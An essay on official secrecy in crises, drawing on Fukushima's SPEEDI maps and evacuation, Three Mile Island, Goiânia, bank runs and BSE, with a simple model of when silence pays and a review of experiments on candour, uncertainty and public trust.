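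Japan had a computer system for predicting where radiation would spread, the System for Prediction of Environmental Emergency Dose Information (SPEEDI). It was supposed to combine data from the plant on the size of a release with the weather and the shape of the land. Those data never arrived, so the staff assumed a release of one becquerel an hour, a minute amount. The resulting maps showed which way the radiation would travel but not how much there would be.

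Officials in Tokyo received these maps from the first day, but the government published none until 23 March and most only weeks later. The science ministry had passed some to the American military on 14 March. On the morning of 12 March, Namie, a town just north of the plant, moved its offices north-west to the district of Tsushima. It told residents to go there or to other places more than 10 km from the plant. *Without SPEEDI, residents fled in direction of radiation* describes how they went in the same direction as the fallout. Thousands of people stayed in Tsushima until 15 March, when the town's officials decided on their own to move everyone further away. The heaviest contamination reached the area that afternoon and evening.

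People still disagree about whether the maps would have helped. In *Verification! Predicted Information Provided from SPEEDI during the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Accident*, Chino compared them with radiation readings taken on the ground. He found that they had predicted the direction of the main releases well, usually with an error of a few hours, but had failed when there was almost no wind. At 6:51 on the morning of 15 March, the government's emergency centre received a map predicting heavy contamination to the north-west by that evening, which would have left time to warn Tsushima. Chino worked for the Japan Atomic Energy Agency, whose predecessor had developed SPEEDI, so he had some interest in defending it, but he tested it against independent measurements.

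The independent commission appointed by the Diet, Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the forecasts were of limited use for deciding on evacuations. Chino judged them afterwards, when he knew which hours mattered. Officials at the time were getting a new map every hour as the wind changed, and they couldn't know when a reactor would next release radiation. Moving people based on one map could have put them in the path of the next release. Japan's new nuclear regulator later decided not to use SPEEDI for evacuations. These are good reasons not to base evacuation orders on the maps, but weaker reasons to withhold them from a town that was choosing where to send its residents.

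The government had less excuse for how it handled actual measurements. On the evening of 15 March, a science ministry team in Namie, outside the evacuation zone, recorded 330 microsieverts an hour. Anyone outdoors there would have reached the normal annual limit for the public in about three hours. The ministry recognised that it might need to explain the danger and consider whether people should leave, but doubted that it could assess the reading alone. The government did not designate the most contaminated places outside the 20 km zone for evacuation until 22 April. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, from the government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at the Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations, found that officials had given too little thought to the victims' circumstances when they monitored radiation, used SPEEDI, ordered evacuations and informed the public.

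### "Meltdown" and the worst case

On the afternoon of 12 March, Koichiro Nakamura, a spokesman for Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, told reporters that the core of one reactor might be melting. NISA soon replaced him at its press conferences, and his successors used vaguer terms. TEPCO spoke of "core damage" and did not confirm meltdowns until May.

For years TEPCO said it had lacked a clear definition of "meltdown". In February 2016 it admitted that at the time of the accident its own manual had defined a meltdown as damage to more than 5 per cent of a core. By 14 March 2011 it had estimated core damage at 55 per cent in one reactor and about 30 per cent in another.

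A panel of lawyers appointed by TEPCO reported in June 2016 that the company's president, Masataka Shimizu, had ordered staff to avoid the word "meltdown". During a televised press conference on 14 March 2011, an employee had handed a vice-president a note and whispered that the prime minister's office did not want him to use the word. The panel presumed that Shimizu had acted on a request from that office. But it had not interviewed Naoto Kan, the prime minister at the time, or his chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, and both denied making one. The report is therefore strong evidence that Shimizu gave the order but weak evidence that the government requested it, especially since TEPCO stood to gain from sharing the blame.

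Japan's government withheld a forecast of how bad the 2011 Fukushima accident could become. On 22 March, Prime Minister Naoto Kan asked Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the Japan Atomic Energy Commission, to describe the worst case. Kondo replied three days later that if another explosion forced workers to abandon the plant, spent fuel stored there could overheat and release far more radiation. People might then have to leave areas up to 170 km away, and the government might need to help those who wanted to leave areas up to 250 km away, including Tokyo. Only a few senior officials saw the document, and the public did not learn its contents until January 2012. Goshi Hosono, the minister in charge of the response to the accident, said that the government had feared causing needless worry and that residents would have had time to leave.

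This is a better case for secrecy than anything at Chernobyl. Kondo was describing a possible event that would probably have unfolded slowly enough for the government to give a warning. More than 30 million people live in and around Tokyo, and if even a small share of them had left at once, they could have blocked roads that emergency crews needed. But the argument weakened as the plant stabilized. By the summer of 2011, publishing Kondo's scenario would not have emptied any cities, and voters would have learned how much danger they had been in.

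### Deaths linked to the evacuation

At the peak, 160,000 people had to leave their homes, according to the International House of Japan (2026). The Diet's commission found that at least 60 patients from hospitals and nursing homes near the plant had died by the end of March from complications of the evacuation. Some had spent hours on buses without medical care.

Fukushima Prefecture has attributed more than 2,300 deaths to the stress, exhaustion and interrupted treatment that followed the disaster, compared with about 1,600 to the earthquake and tsunami. Some of the 2,300 had lost their homes to the tsunami and would have had to move anyway. But neighbouring Miyagi has recorded fewer than 1,000 such deaths, even though the tsunami killed several times as many people there, so the nuclear evacuation probably explains most of the difference between the two prefectures. No resident is known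 to have died from the radiation, partly because people left and the wind blew much of the radioactive material out to sea.

These deaths give officials a serious reason to worry about frightening people into leaving. Many elderly patients would have been safer staying indoors for a few days until proper transport was arranged. But most of the early victims were moved under government orders and were not fleeing alarming news. Hospital managers knew little more than their distance from the plant and that they had been told to leave. If they had known how much radiation to expect, they could have weighed it against the danger of the journey.

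### The belief in absolute safety

For decades, Japan's government and power companies told towns hosting nuclear plants that a severe accident could not happen. Japanese critics call this official faith in reactors the "safety myth". In 1992 the Nuclear Safety Commission declared such accidents practically inconceivable and left precautions against them to the companies. Preparing openly for an evacuation would have contradicted the assurance given to the towns.

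In 2006 the commission considered adopting international guidance that called for people near a plant to leave as soon as a serious accident began. NISA objected that this would make residents anxious, and its head told the commissioners not to "wake a sleeping child". The proposal went no further. NISA had also avoided stricter safety standards for fear of losing public trust, but its objection to the evacuation guidance directly affected what people could do in an emergency.

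In March 2011, emergency plans for the Fukushima Daiichi plant covered a radius of about 10 km, half the distance that the government had to evacuate. Drills had not prepared anyone for a severe accident combined with an earthquake. The local emergency centre, 5 km from the reactors, had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, and its staff had to abandon it on 15 March. The Diet's commission found that only about a fifth of residents in the town hosting the plant knew about the accident when the government issued its first evacuation order. The earthquake had also cut telephone lines and damaged roads, so even good plans would have partly failed. But without a tested way to move people safely, officials had more reason to fear how residents would react to bad news.

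Pripyat had no plan either. In his foreword to the 1992 review, the IAEA's director general wrote that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Soviet secrecy kept operators from understanding their reactor, whereas the Japanese assurances did most of their harm outside the plant, in town halls and hospitals. Governments and residents have again disagreed about evacuation plans as Japanese reactors have restarted, according to the International House of Japan.

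## Do people panic when they are told of a danger?

People seldom panic when they learn of a danger, if panic means fleeing wildly and abandoning or trampling one another. Sociologists have looked for such behaviour in fires, earthquakes and air raids for more than half a century and have found very little of it. This weakens the reason British, Soviet and Japanese officials had for keeping quiet, but does not eliminate it, because frightened people who act sensibly can still block roads, stop buying a region's food or cause a sound bank to fail.

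### Panic, fear and precaution

*The Sociology of Panic* (Quarantelli, 2001) distinguishes two main senses of "panic". The older is extreme and groundless fear, named after the Greek god Pan, who could supposedly terrify people when nothing threatened them. The other is flight in which people abandon even the strongest social norms, as when parents leave small children behind to save themselves. Flight is easier to study because researchers can establish what people did more reliably than what they felt.

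According to *Common Misconceptions about Disasters*, people usually flee in panic only when they think they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the ways out seem to be closing, running seems the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Miners in a collapsed pit tend not to panic, because they see no way out. A family told that the local milk contains radioactive iodine has good reason to worry but does not face these conditions.

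Observers often confuse fear, precaution and costly overreaction. Fear is a feeling that most people in a disaster have. Precaution is a reasonable response to what people know at the time, even if the danger never arrives. A costly overreaction is out of proportion to the danger, such as refusing to buy shirts from a city because somebody found a radioactive object there. A few days after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, officials warned that aftershocks might cause another, and thousands of people moved to higher ground. No second wave came, and media reports described this precaution as panic, as Sandman and Lanard (2005) point out in *Tsunami Risk Communication*.

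### Fires, crushes and a fictional reactor accident

In *Panic*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2002) describes a disaster in which panic seemed likely, the 1977 fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky. About 1,200 people were in a room with three exits. When staff told them to leave, most filed calmly towards the two side doors. Once smoke and flames came in, some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables, but they did not attack the people in front of them. The fire killed 165 people. Clarke thinks that panic probably caused none of the deaths, and that more people would have escaped if they had felt some urgency sooner.

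In 1979, 11 people died in a crush outside a rock concert in Cincinnati. People nearby formed a cordon around those who had fallen, but the crowd behind did not know what was happening and kept pushing. In both disasters, people died partly because those present did not know how much danger they or others were in, which counts against withholding information to keep a crowd calm.

The best-known evidence that people do panic is the American radio play of 1938 about an invasion from Mars. A 1940 study by Hadley Cantril made it the standard example of mass panic. Quarantelli objects that only 12 per cent of the audience thought it might be news, and that the study's stories of people fleeing came from newspapers rather than from its own survey. In 1973 a Swedish station broadcast a fictitious news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic.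 A later survey of the audience found that fewer than 10 per cent had believed the programme, fewer than 1 per cent had done anything about it, and nobody had fled. The survey is good evidence that journalists can report a panic that did not happen, but weaker evidence of how people would react to a warning they believed.

Quarantelli, who helped found the Disaster Research Center, told Clarke that nearly 700 field studies had produced only "a very few marginal instances" of anything like panic. Mawson (2005) reviewed research on combat, air raids, fires and other disasters, and also found that mass panic was uncommon and that people mostly helped one another. Clarke acknowledges exceptions, including uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm during the Second World War and some stampedes at football matches.

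Clarke also concedes that nobody has surveyed all disasters, so there are no statistics on how often panic occurs. *Conceptualizing Responses to Extreme Events* (2003) limits the claim further, calling panic rare "at least in the United States". The claim also depends partly on how panic is defined. When a construction worker who had escaped from the World Trade Center spoke of "a mass panic" on the stairs, Clarke took him to be describing fear. That is probably right, since almost everyone below the floors the planes hit got out alive. But officials often use "panic" to mean more than people trampling each other, and they cannot predict from research on stairwells how a warning will affect traffic or food prices.

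### Why officials expect panic

*Elites and Panic* (Clarke and Chess, 2008) examines how people in authority may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. Its many examples include the authors' own research on the anthrax attacks of 2001, when somebody posted letters containing deadly spores to American politicians and news organisations. Clarke and Chess called their argument "evocative, not definitive", and it is weaker than the evidence that panic is rare. The examples show that officials repeatedly expect panic that does not come, but they do not establish how often this happens.

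One plausible explanation for the mistake is that panic is a convenient diagnosis after a disaster, because it blames the victims. In 2001 about 130 people died in a stadium in Ghana after police fired tear gas into a crowd of some 30,000 and people found the exits locked. Clarke argues that calling this a panic draws attention away from the police and the locks. Another explanation is that officials who expect the public to panic have a reason to want more control. *Disaster Beliefs and Institutional Interests* (2003) found the belief in panic gaining ground again after the attacks of September 2001, together with the idea that disasters call for a hierarchy of command.

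The risk communication advisers Sandman and Lanard (2003) put more weight on officials' feelings. They argue that officials are right to expect criticism for frightening people, but wrong to think that people will find the fear unbearable. They call the result "panic panic", an official's own panicky feeling that the public is about to panic.

Officials rarely admit during a crisis that they are playing down a danger to avoid panic. President Donald Trump did so in recorded interviews with the journalist Bob Woodward. On 7 February 2020 he told Woodward that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than even severe flu, while playing it down in public. On 19 March he said he still liked playing it down, "because I don't want to create a panic". A commentary in The Conversation doubted that this was his only motive, since a strong economy was his main advantage in an election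 year. New York's Democratic governor, Andrew Cuomo, voiced a similar concern the same day, calling fear "more contagious than the virus", according to City Journal's *The Trust Deficit*. Some alarm would have been useful, because people could slow the disease by keeping apart.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. Clarke writes that the company's representatives kept the seriousness of the accident from residents, and even from the authorities, hoping to reduce "panic and concern". On 29 March the state governor, Dick Thornburgh, said he saw no cause for alarm, including for pregnant women and small children. The next day he advised pregnant women and families with preschool children living within five miles of the plant to leave.

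His advice covered a few thousand people, but by the usual estimates more than 140,000 left. WITF's *Could a Three Mile Island related mass evacuation happen today* (2019) quotes one lesson, that there is little point in telling only certain groups near a plant to leave, because everyone else will then leave too. Emergency planners call the extra departures a shadow evacuation, and they happen in hurricanes as well. About 6.8 million people fled Hurricane Irma in Florida in 2017, some 3 million of them from places under no evacuation order, and drivers sat on the highways for hours.

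This shows that a limited warning may not stay limited, which is a good reason for official caution, but it is weak evidence that people panicked. Small children leave with their parents, and usually with their brothers and sisters. People living six miles away had little reason to trust a five-mile limit, especially when the governor had reassured pregnant women only the day before. Over that weekend, even federal officials worried that hydrogen inside the reactor might explode. Most of those who left stayed with friends or relatives and were home within days.

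The evacuation also doesn't show what candour would have done, since residents were reacting to a sudden partial warning after two days of reassurance. The main danger was congestion. The accident released very little radiation, but in a worse one, cars from 15 miles away could have delayed families who lived beside the plant. Moving people can also be dangerous in itself, as the deaths of hospital patients around Fukushima later showed. Planners can reduce both risks by expecting a shadow evacuation and by telling people further out why they should wait.

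### The queue at Goiânia

In September 1987 two scavengers in Goiânia, a Brazilian city of about a million people, took apart a cancer-treatment machine that a clinic had abandoned. It contained caesium-137, a radioactive powder that glowed blue in the dark. They sold the remains to a junkyard owner, whose friends and relatives took pieces home, and some rubbed the powder on their skin. Sixteen days passed before a doctor and a physicist worked out what was making people ill. Four people died, including a six-year-old girl.

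Once the news was out, people queued at a stadium to be checked with a Geiger counter. The IAEA's summary of the accident, *Radiation sources*, reports that some 112,000 people were monitored, of whom 249 were contaminated. The Radiation Studies Branch's *Psychological First Aid in Radiation Disasters* says about three-quarters came of their own accord because they feared radiation. Petterson, who visited the city twice, writes in *The Reality of Perception* (1988) that the government had tried to calm people and discourage them from coming. By the following spring, the number monitored had passed 125,000, about one resident in eight.

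About 5,000 of the first 60,000 people screened in Goiânia had rashes, vomiting, diarrhoea or similar symptoms, but none of them was contaminated. Petterson considers this his most important finding and takes it as evidence that fear can make people ill. It may be such evidence, but most of the 5,000 said their symptoms had begun before they heard the news. Petterson had not interviewed any of them, and he gives no figure for how many people in the city have a rash or an upset stomach in an ordinary month.

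The economic damage is better documented. Within two weeks the wholesale value of the state's farm produce fell by half, although the farms lay outside the city and nobody had found any contaminated crops. Hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned residents away, some airline pilots refused to fly with them, and people in São Paulo stoned cars with Goiânia number plates. More than 8,000 residents obtained certificates stating they were uncontaminated. Public pressure also affected the clean-up. The IAEA found that the authorities had set far stricter limits than the costs and benefits justified, and so had to store 3,500 cubic metres of waste, more than 275 lorry loads.

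Petterson's fuller account, *Goiania Incident Case Study* (1988), was commissioned partly by the state of Nevada, which was fighting a federal plan to bury nuclear waste there and stood to benefit from evidence that a small accident could ruin a local economy. The study also relies on the supposed Martian panic of 1938, which Quarantelli rejects. But the evidence for the fall in prices does not depend on that comparison, and officials have good reason to fear that sort of harm.

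Petterson dates the general alarm to a sensational television broadcast from São Paulo on 1 October, not to the low-key newspaper reports that came first. How people heard the news therefore seems to have mattered a good deal. He blames the media for exaggerating, but in a survey he cites, 34 per cent of respondents thought the media had understated the facts and 27 per cent thought they had overstated them. Much of the damage was temporary, as hotel bookings had almost recovered by April.

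Silence would have been worse, because pieces of the source were lying in people's homes, and the authorities could not have found them all or evacuated the streets without explaining why. Even the screening, which Petterson treats mainly as a measure of unfounded fear, found people who needed to wash or burn their clothes. Some of the scavengers most likely to have handled the caesium avoided screening because they feared what their neighbours would do if they tested positive.

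### When fear causes the failure

Quarantelli leaves financial panics to economists, and his findings about fires do not carry over to them. A bank lends out most of its deposits and keeps little in cash. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100, holds 10 in cash and has made loans worth 95. It is solvent, because its assets are worth 105. But if it had to sell the loans in a hurry, they might fetch only 60, so it could pay out no more than 70 at short notice. Even a calm, public-spirited depositor who expects the others to withdraw more than that should withdraw before they do. If enough depositors act on this expectation, the bank fails even though it was solvent.

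A warning can create the danger it describes. In 1999 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried that people who feared computers would misread the year 2000 might rush to withdraw their savings. The Conversation describes two Australian cases. In 1974 the premier of South Australia, Don Dunstan, used a loudhailer to tell anxious customers of the Hindmarsh Building Society that it was solvent and that the state treasury backed it. In October 2008 the federal government learned that several banks were seeing abnormal withdrawals and that one, Suncorp, had come close to insolvency. It kept this secret while it guaranteed about A$2 trillion of deposits.

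The guarantee mattered as much as the silence, because it removed the depositors' reason to run: the government would repay them even if the bank failed. Without a guarantee, or if the bank had really been insolvent, silence would have helped well-informed customers withdraw their money at the expense of everyone else.

The exception applies only where people's belief in a danger makes the danger worse. Telling people about infected beef did not spread the infection to more cattle, and banning mercury-contaminated fish would not have increased the contamination. A nuclear evacuation is an intermediate case, because each extra car slows the others but does not affect the reactor.

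### When does silence pay?

A simple inequality sets these costs against one another. Let A be the harm from alarm that silence avoids, H the harm to people left unwarned, q the chance of exposure and D the damage that exposure does. Silence pays only if

A > H + qD

Suppose that A = 10, H = 4 and D = 20, all in the same unit. If nobody will ever find out, silence does 4 units of harm and prevents 10. Each increase of 0.1 in the chance of exposure, q, adds 2 units of harm, so harm and benefit are equal at q = 0.3, and above that silence does more harm than good. In general, the break-even chance is (A − H)/D. If H is at least as large as A, silence never does more good than harm, even if the secret is never exposed.

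Small errors in A and H change the break-even chance a great deal. If A is 7 instead of 10, the break-even chance falls from 0.3 to 0.15. Raising D from 20 to 40 has the same effect, so in this example an error of 3 about alarm matters as much as an error of 20 about the damage from exposure.

Officials tend to overestimate A because they expect panic and count sensible precautions as harm. They also forget to count only the alarm that silence prevents, since some alarm spreads anyway, as the rumours in Kiev after Chernobyl showed. Researchers can underestimate A if they look only for reckless flight and leave out harm such as the halving of farm prices at Goiânia.

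Officials can easily underestimate the harm from withholding a warning (H) when they feel that the danger will never arise, as many officials handling mad cow disease did. Sandman and Lanard believe that fear of causing panic helped to stop officials from warning people about the 2004 tsunami, which killed more than 200,000. H should also include the harm that results when other people neglect precautions because they have heard that all is well, as happened with the careful removal of spinal cord in British slaughterhouses.

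The chance of exposure grows with time. A secret with a 5 per cent chance of coming out each year has a 30 per cent chance of coming out within seven years, so silence that is worthwhile over a weekend may not be over a decade. Estimating q, the chance of exposure, from the famous cases alone would overstate it, because all of them came out. But exposure is more likely, and more damaging, when people have been hurt, so multiplying an average q by an average D, the damage from exposure, understates the expected damage.

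An official who causes alarm also faces criticism the same week, while the public suffers the harm of silence, and a successor may be in office by the time the silence is exposed. Officials could therefore judge all four terms correctly and still have a personal reason to keep quiet. The inequality also compares only silence and speech, but officials can often make A smaller by the way they speak, for example by announcing a deposit guarantee or advising people to use powdered milk for eight weeks.

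D is the hardest term to put a number on, partly because it includes later warnings that people ignore. While destroying its stock of chemical weapons, the US Army said none of the chemicals could escape. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and the Army then said nearby communities had been in no danger. Researchers at the University of Arizona found that many people did not trust the Army's promises. Clarke worries that if a dangerous cloud of mustard gas drifts towards a town, the residents may not believe the Army's warning.

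## What does silence do to public trust once it is exposed?

When people learn that officials knew of a danger and kept quiet, they usually trust those officials less. How far trust falls, and for how long, depends on what people believed beforehand, how much harm they suffered and how confidently officials reassured them. Much of the debate starts from trust asymmetry, the hypothesis that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. Tufekci, in *Covid a lesson for officials on fragility of trust*, repeats the saying that trust is "built in drops and lost in buckets", and argues that American health officials lost it by hiding their doubts during the pandemic. If the hypothesis is right, the damage from exposure, D in the inequality about when silence is worthwhile, is large and slow to repair.

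### Slovic's 45 news items

The psychologist Paul Slovic made the hypothesis well known in a 1993 paper. The paper drew on a survey in which he asked 103 college students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community (archived as *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*; Slovic 1998). The students read 45 invented news items about the plant, treating each as if it were the only thing they had heard. They said whether each item would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers and rated the strength of the effect from 1 to 7.

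Bad news affected trust far more than good news did. The only trust-building item with much impact was the creation of a local board with legal power to shut the plant down. Slovic suggested several reasons for the difference. An accident is a definite event, while safety consists of days on which nothing happens. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. Once they distrust an organisation, they avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

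The study has obvious weaknesses. The students were predicting how they would react to a fictional plant, and the good and bad items were not equally surprising. People learn something new about the managers from a cover-up, but they already expect careful staff training. Mathew White and Richard Eiser found in 2005 that the asymmetry depended partly on how specific the news was and how dangerous people thought the hazard was.

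### The effect of prior beliefs

The students may also have already disliked nuclear power, so that bad news confirmed their opinion. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tested this explanation in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* with a questionnaire about genetically modified (GM) food, which most British people then opposed. Their 396 respondents judged how good and bad events would affect their trust in how GM food was regulated.

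Bad events had more impact than good ones on average, as in Slovic's study. But people with firm views for or against GM food interpreted events to fit those views, which accounted for most of the pattern. Bad events still had more impact among people with intermediate views, and Poortinga and Pidgeon concluded that bad news may really be more informative to them.

When official silence about a technology is exposed, its committed opponents have little trust left to lose, and its committed supporters will tend to explain the silence away. The undecided are the most likely to change their minds, and a national average can hide a large change among them. Lost trust can be hard to recover, perhaps because someone who has become a firm sceptic may see later openness as a publicity exercise.

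### When "safe" stops carrying information

Trust asymmetry does not have to come from bias. Suppose that a product has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous and that officials know whether it is. They say "safe" whenever the product is safe, and also in 20 per cent of the dangerous cases. Of 1,000 such products, 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous, so officials call 920 of them safe, including 20 that are not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives the chance of danger once they have said "safe":

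P(danger | "safe") = (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2%

The statement has cut the chance of danger from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If officials call all 1,000 products safe, 100 of them are dangerous and the chance stays at 10 per cent. The public then learns nothing from the statements, even though nine out of ten are correct.

In practice people do not know which kind of official they are dealing with. Suppose that somebody is 90 per cent sure that officials are of the first, selective kind, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that they say "safe" about everything. If officials call a product safe and it is, this person learns nothing about them, because both kinds would have said the same. If the product turns out to be dangerous, the person should become much less confident that the officials are selective:

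(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 64%

A second false reassurance lowers the figure to about 26 per cent. Only a warning can raise it again, however many correct reassurances follow, because officials who call everything safe never give warnings.

British ministers kept saying beef was safe even after a cat and then teenagers had fallen ill, so the public could reasonably have concluded that ministers would say so regardless of the evidence.

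By the same reasoning, people should readily believe a warning from officials who usually reassure them. Clarke's worry that residents would ignore an Army warning about escaping mustard gas assumes a deeper distrust, in which people no longer expect any official statement to reflect the facts. The example also treats safety as a yes-or-no matter that officials know for certain, when they usually have incomplete evidence and could say so.

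### Does candour cost trust?

During the pandemic, Petersen, Bor and colleagues tested whether unwelcome information lowers or raises trust. Their preregistered experiments, reported in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (2021), involved more than 13,000 people, half of them Danes and half Americans. Participants read different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine, some specific about its advantages, some specific about its drawbacks, and others vague. According to Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, a description of drawbacks might say that the vaccine was less effective than a flu vaccine, while a vague one called it "sufficiently effective" with "acceptable" side effects.

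In an experiment about an imaginary vaccine, disclosing drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague messages did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Officials who stay vague to protect a vaccination campaign may therefore lose trust without gaining any vaccinations. But participants answered straight after reading the messages, and the experiment did not test how people react when they later discover that something was hidden from them.

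A British experiment in April 2021 used more realistic messages. The Communication Initiative reports that 2,928 adults each read one of three texts about Covid vaccines. One was a persuasive text adapted from the health service's website, and another was a balanced text that gave the benefits, the risks and the quality of the evidence. Readers found the balanced text no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine trusted it slightly more, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

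Officials also fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. One group saw only the figure, a second also saw a range, and a third read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

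The results use Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. Across the four experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly (d = −0.15) and had almost no effect on trust in its source (d = −0.03). Saying in words that the number was uncertain lowered trust more, both in the number (d = −0.55) and in its source (d = −0.21).

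van der Bles and colleagues then tried the idea on the BBC News website on 15 October 2019. Visitors saw one of three versions of a story about unemployment, one of which said the rate had risen to an estimated 3.9 per cent, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". Among the 1,531 who answered questions afterwards, the range had no detectable effect on trust in the figure or in the statisticians. These readers already trusted the statisticians, and unemployment figures do not frighten people as a poison in the milk might.

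The finding has since held for Covid, a more alarming subject. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 per cent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 per cent slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it. Saying only that the number was uncertain lowered trust in both. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, found that a range did little harm to trust even when the number was a forecast of deaths.

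People interpret ranges differently, which these averages don't show. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, reports that between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty or incompetence. If a government gives ranges, some people will still accuse it of hiding something.

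### Doubt that the evidence does not support

Candour can also damage trust if officials express more doubt than the evidence supports. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. A large body of research has found no such link. CIDRAP's *Words matter* describes an experiment, published in Science in 2026, in which 2,989 American adults read the old text, the new text or neither. Those who read the new text thought vaccines riskier, were less willing to have them and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar whatever their politics.

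The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) quotes a co-author explaining that stressing uncertainty where scientists broadly agree creates doubt "out of proportion to the evidence". This result limits the earlier findings, since readers cannot easily tell honest uncertainty from exaggerated doubt, but the researchers did not consider it an argument against openness.

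The new CDC text also said that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link, which amounted to accusing them of silence about a known risk. This accusation may have caused part of the loss of trust, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the statement of uncertainty. The experiment does suggest that an allegation of official silence can damage trust even when there was no danger to hide.

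### Confident claims that later prove wrong

The experiments on ranges end before participants learn whether the number was right, but Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) included that step in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020 they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid vaccine. Half heard that it was 60 per cent effective and had a very good chance of working for them. The other half heard that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and that there might be things nobody yet knew. Everyone then read that the best new research put the figure nearer 40 per cent.

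The two groups trusted the representative equally after the initial announcement, so sounding certain had not increased trust. After the bad news, those who had heard the confident version trusted the representative less than the other group did (d = 0.34), and their willingness to be vaccinated had also fallen further. These differences appeared even though the new figure lay outside the range given in the cautious version. But the cautious version differed in several ways, so the benefit may have come from its explanation or modest tone rather than the range. The sample was also small and 71 per cent female.

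Stedtnitz and colleagues ran a larger and more tightly controlled test on 2,165 British adults the following month. Both groups saw the same estimate of how safe or effective a vaccine was, but only one saw the range around it. Seeing the range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. When later data turned out worse than the estimate but just inside the range, people who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The experiment did not measure trust in government, so it supports only part of the earlier result.

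In all of this research, the people making the announcement could have been honestly mistaken. When official silence is exposed, the public learns that officials already had reasons for doubt, which most people would judge more harshly. The experiments therefore probably understate the damage from exposure.

### Britain after BSE

The public learned what had gone wrong over beef first from the government's announcement in March 1996 and then from the Phillips inquiry's report in October 2000. The polling company MORI had been asking British people since 1983 which professions they trusted to tell the truth. A little over a third trusted civil servants in 1993, and about the same proportion did in 1997, the year after the announcement. The figure was close to half by early 2000 and only slightly lower a few months after the inquiry reported.

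These polls do not support the idea that BSE destroyed trust in government as a whole, but they are a crude measure. Few people asked about civil servants in general would have been thinking of the agriculture ministry, and Labour's election victory in May 1997 may have raised the later figures. The inquiry concluded more narrowly that confidence in official statements about risk had suffered, and MORI did not ask about that.

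There is better evidence that distrust spread to GM food, which reached British shops in 1996. The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) treats the BSE and GM food controversies as examples of the same failure in how British governments handled risk. Lancaster University researchers held focus groups soon after the 1996 announcement, and people discussing GM food cited BSE as a reason not to believe official assurances. Taylor-Gooby's *Social Divisions of Trust* argues that deference to officially approved judgements was giving way to scepticism, but it draws on surveys from 2002 and 2003, which cannot show what people thought before BSE.

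Opposition to GM food was just as strong in countries with no BSE cases, so BSE was not the only cause. More than 1.2 million Austrians signed a petition against genetic engineering in 1997, four years before Austria found its first infected cow. They had heard the news from Britain, but their own government had not misled them about British beef. BSE probably gave British people a ready argument against official assurances about food and strengthened an opposition that would have existed anyway.

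The distrust does not seem to have spread to everything or lasted indefinitely. MORI found that about six in ten British people trusted scientists in 1997, and more than eight in ten did by the mid-2010s. On a visit to London in 2021, Tufekci was surprised that people hardly knew which Covid vaccine they had received and had simply gone when the health service called them. She attributed this to trust built up over decades. Her account is anecdotal, but about nine in ten British adults had at least one dose, a generation after the BSE crisis.

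### Japan after Fukushima

Trust fell much further in Japan. Edelman, a public relations company, surveys trust in many countries each year. Between its surveys before and after the 2011 accident, the share of well-educated, well-paid Japanese people who trusted the government fell from about half to about a quarter, and the share who trusted energy companies fell from about three-quarters to under a third. After the accident, fewer than one in ten considered a government official a credible source of information. These respondents were not typical of the population, but that cannot explain so large a drop.

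Scientists also lost trust, though not nearly as much. According to the Japanese government's 2012 science white paper, around 80 per cent of people thought scientists were trustworthy before the disaster, and about 65 per cent did afterwards. Most scientists had nothing to do with nuclear power, so some distrust evidently spread beyond the people responsible.

Opposition to nuclear power lasted for more than a decade. In February 2023 an Asahi Shimbun poll found for the first time since the accident that more people supported restarting reactors than opposed it, by about 51 per cent to 42. Electricity prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, so people may have accepted the reactors to get cheaper power, without trusting their regulators any more than before.

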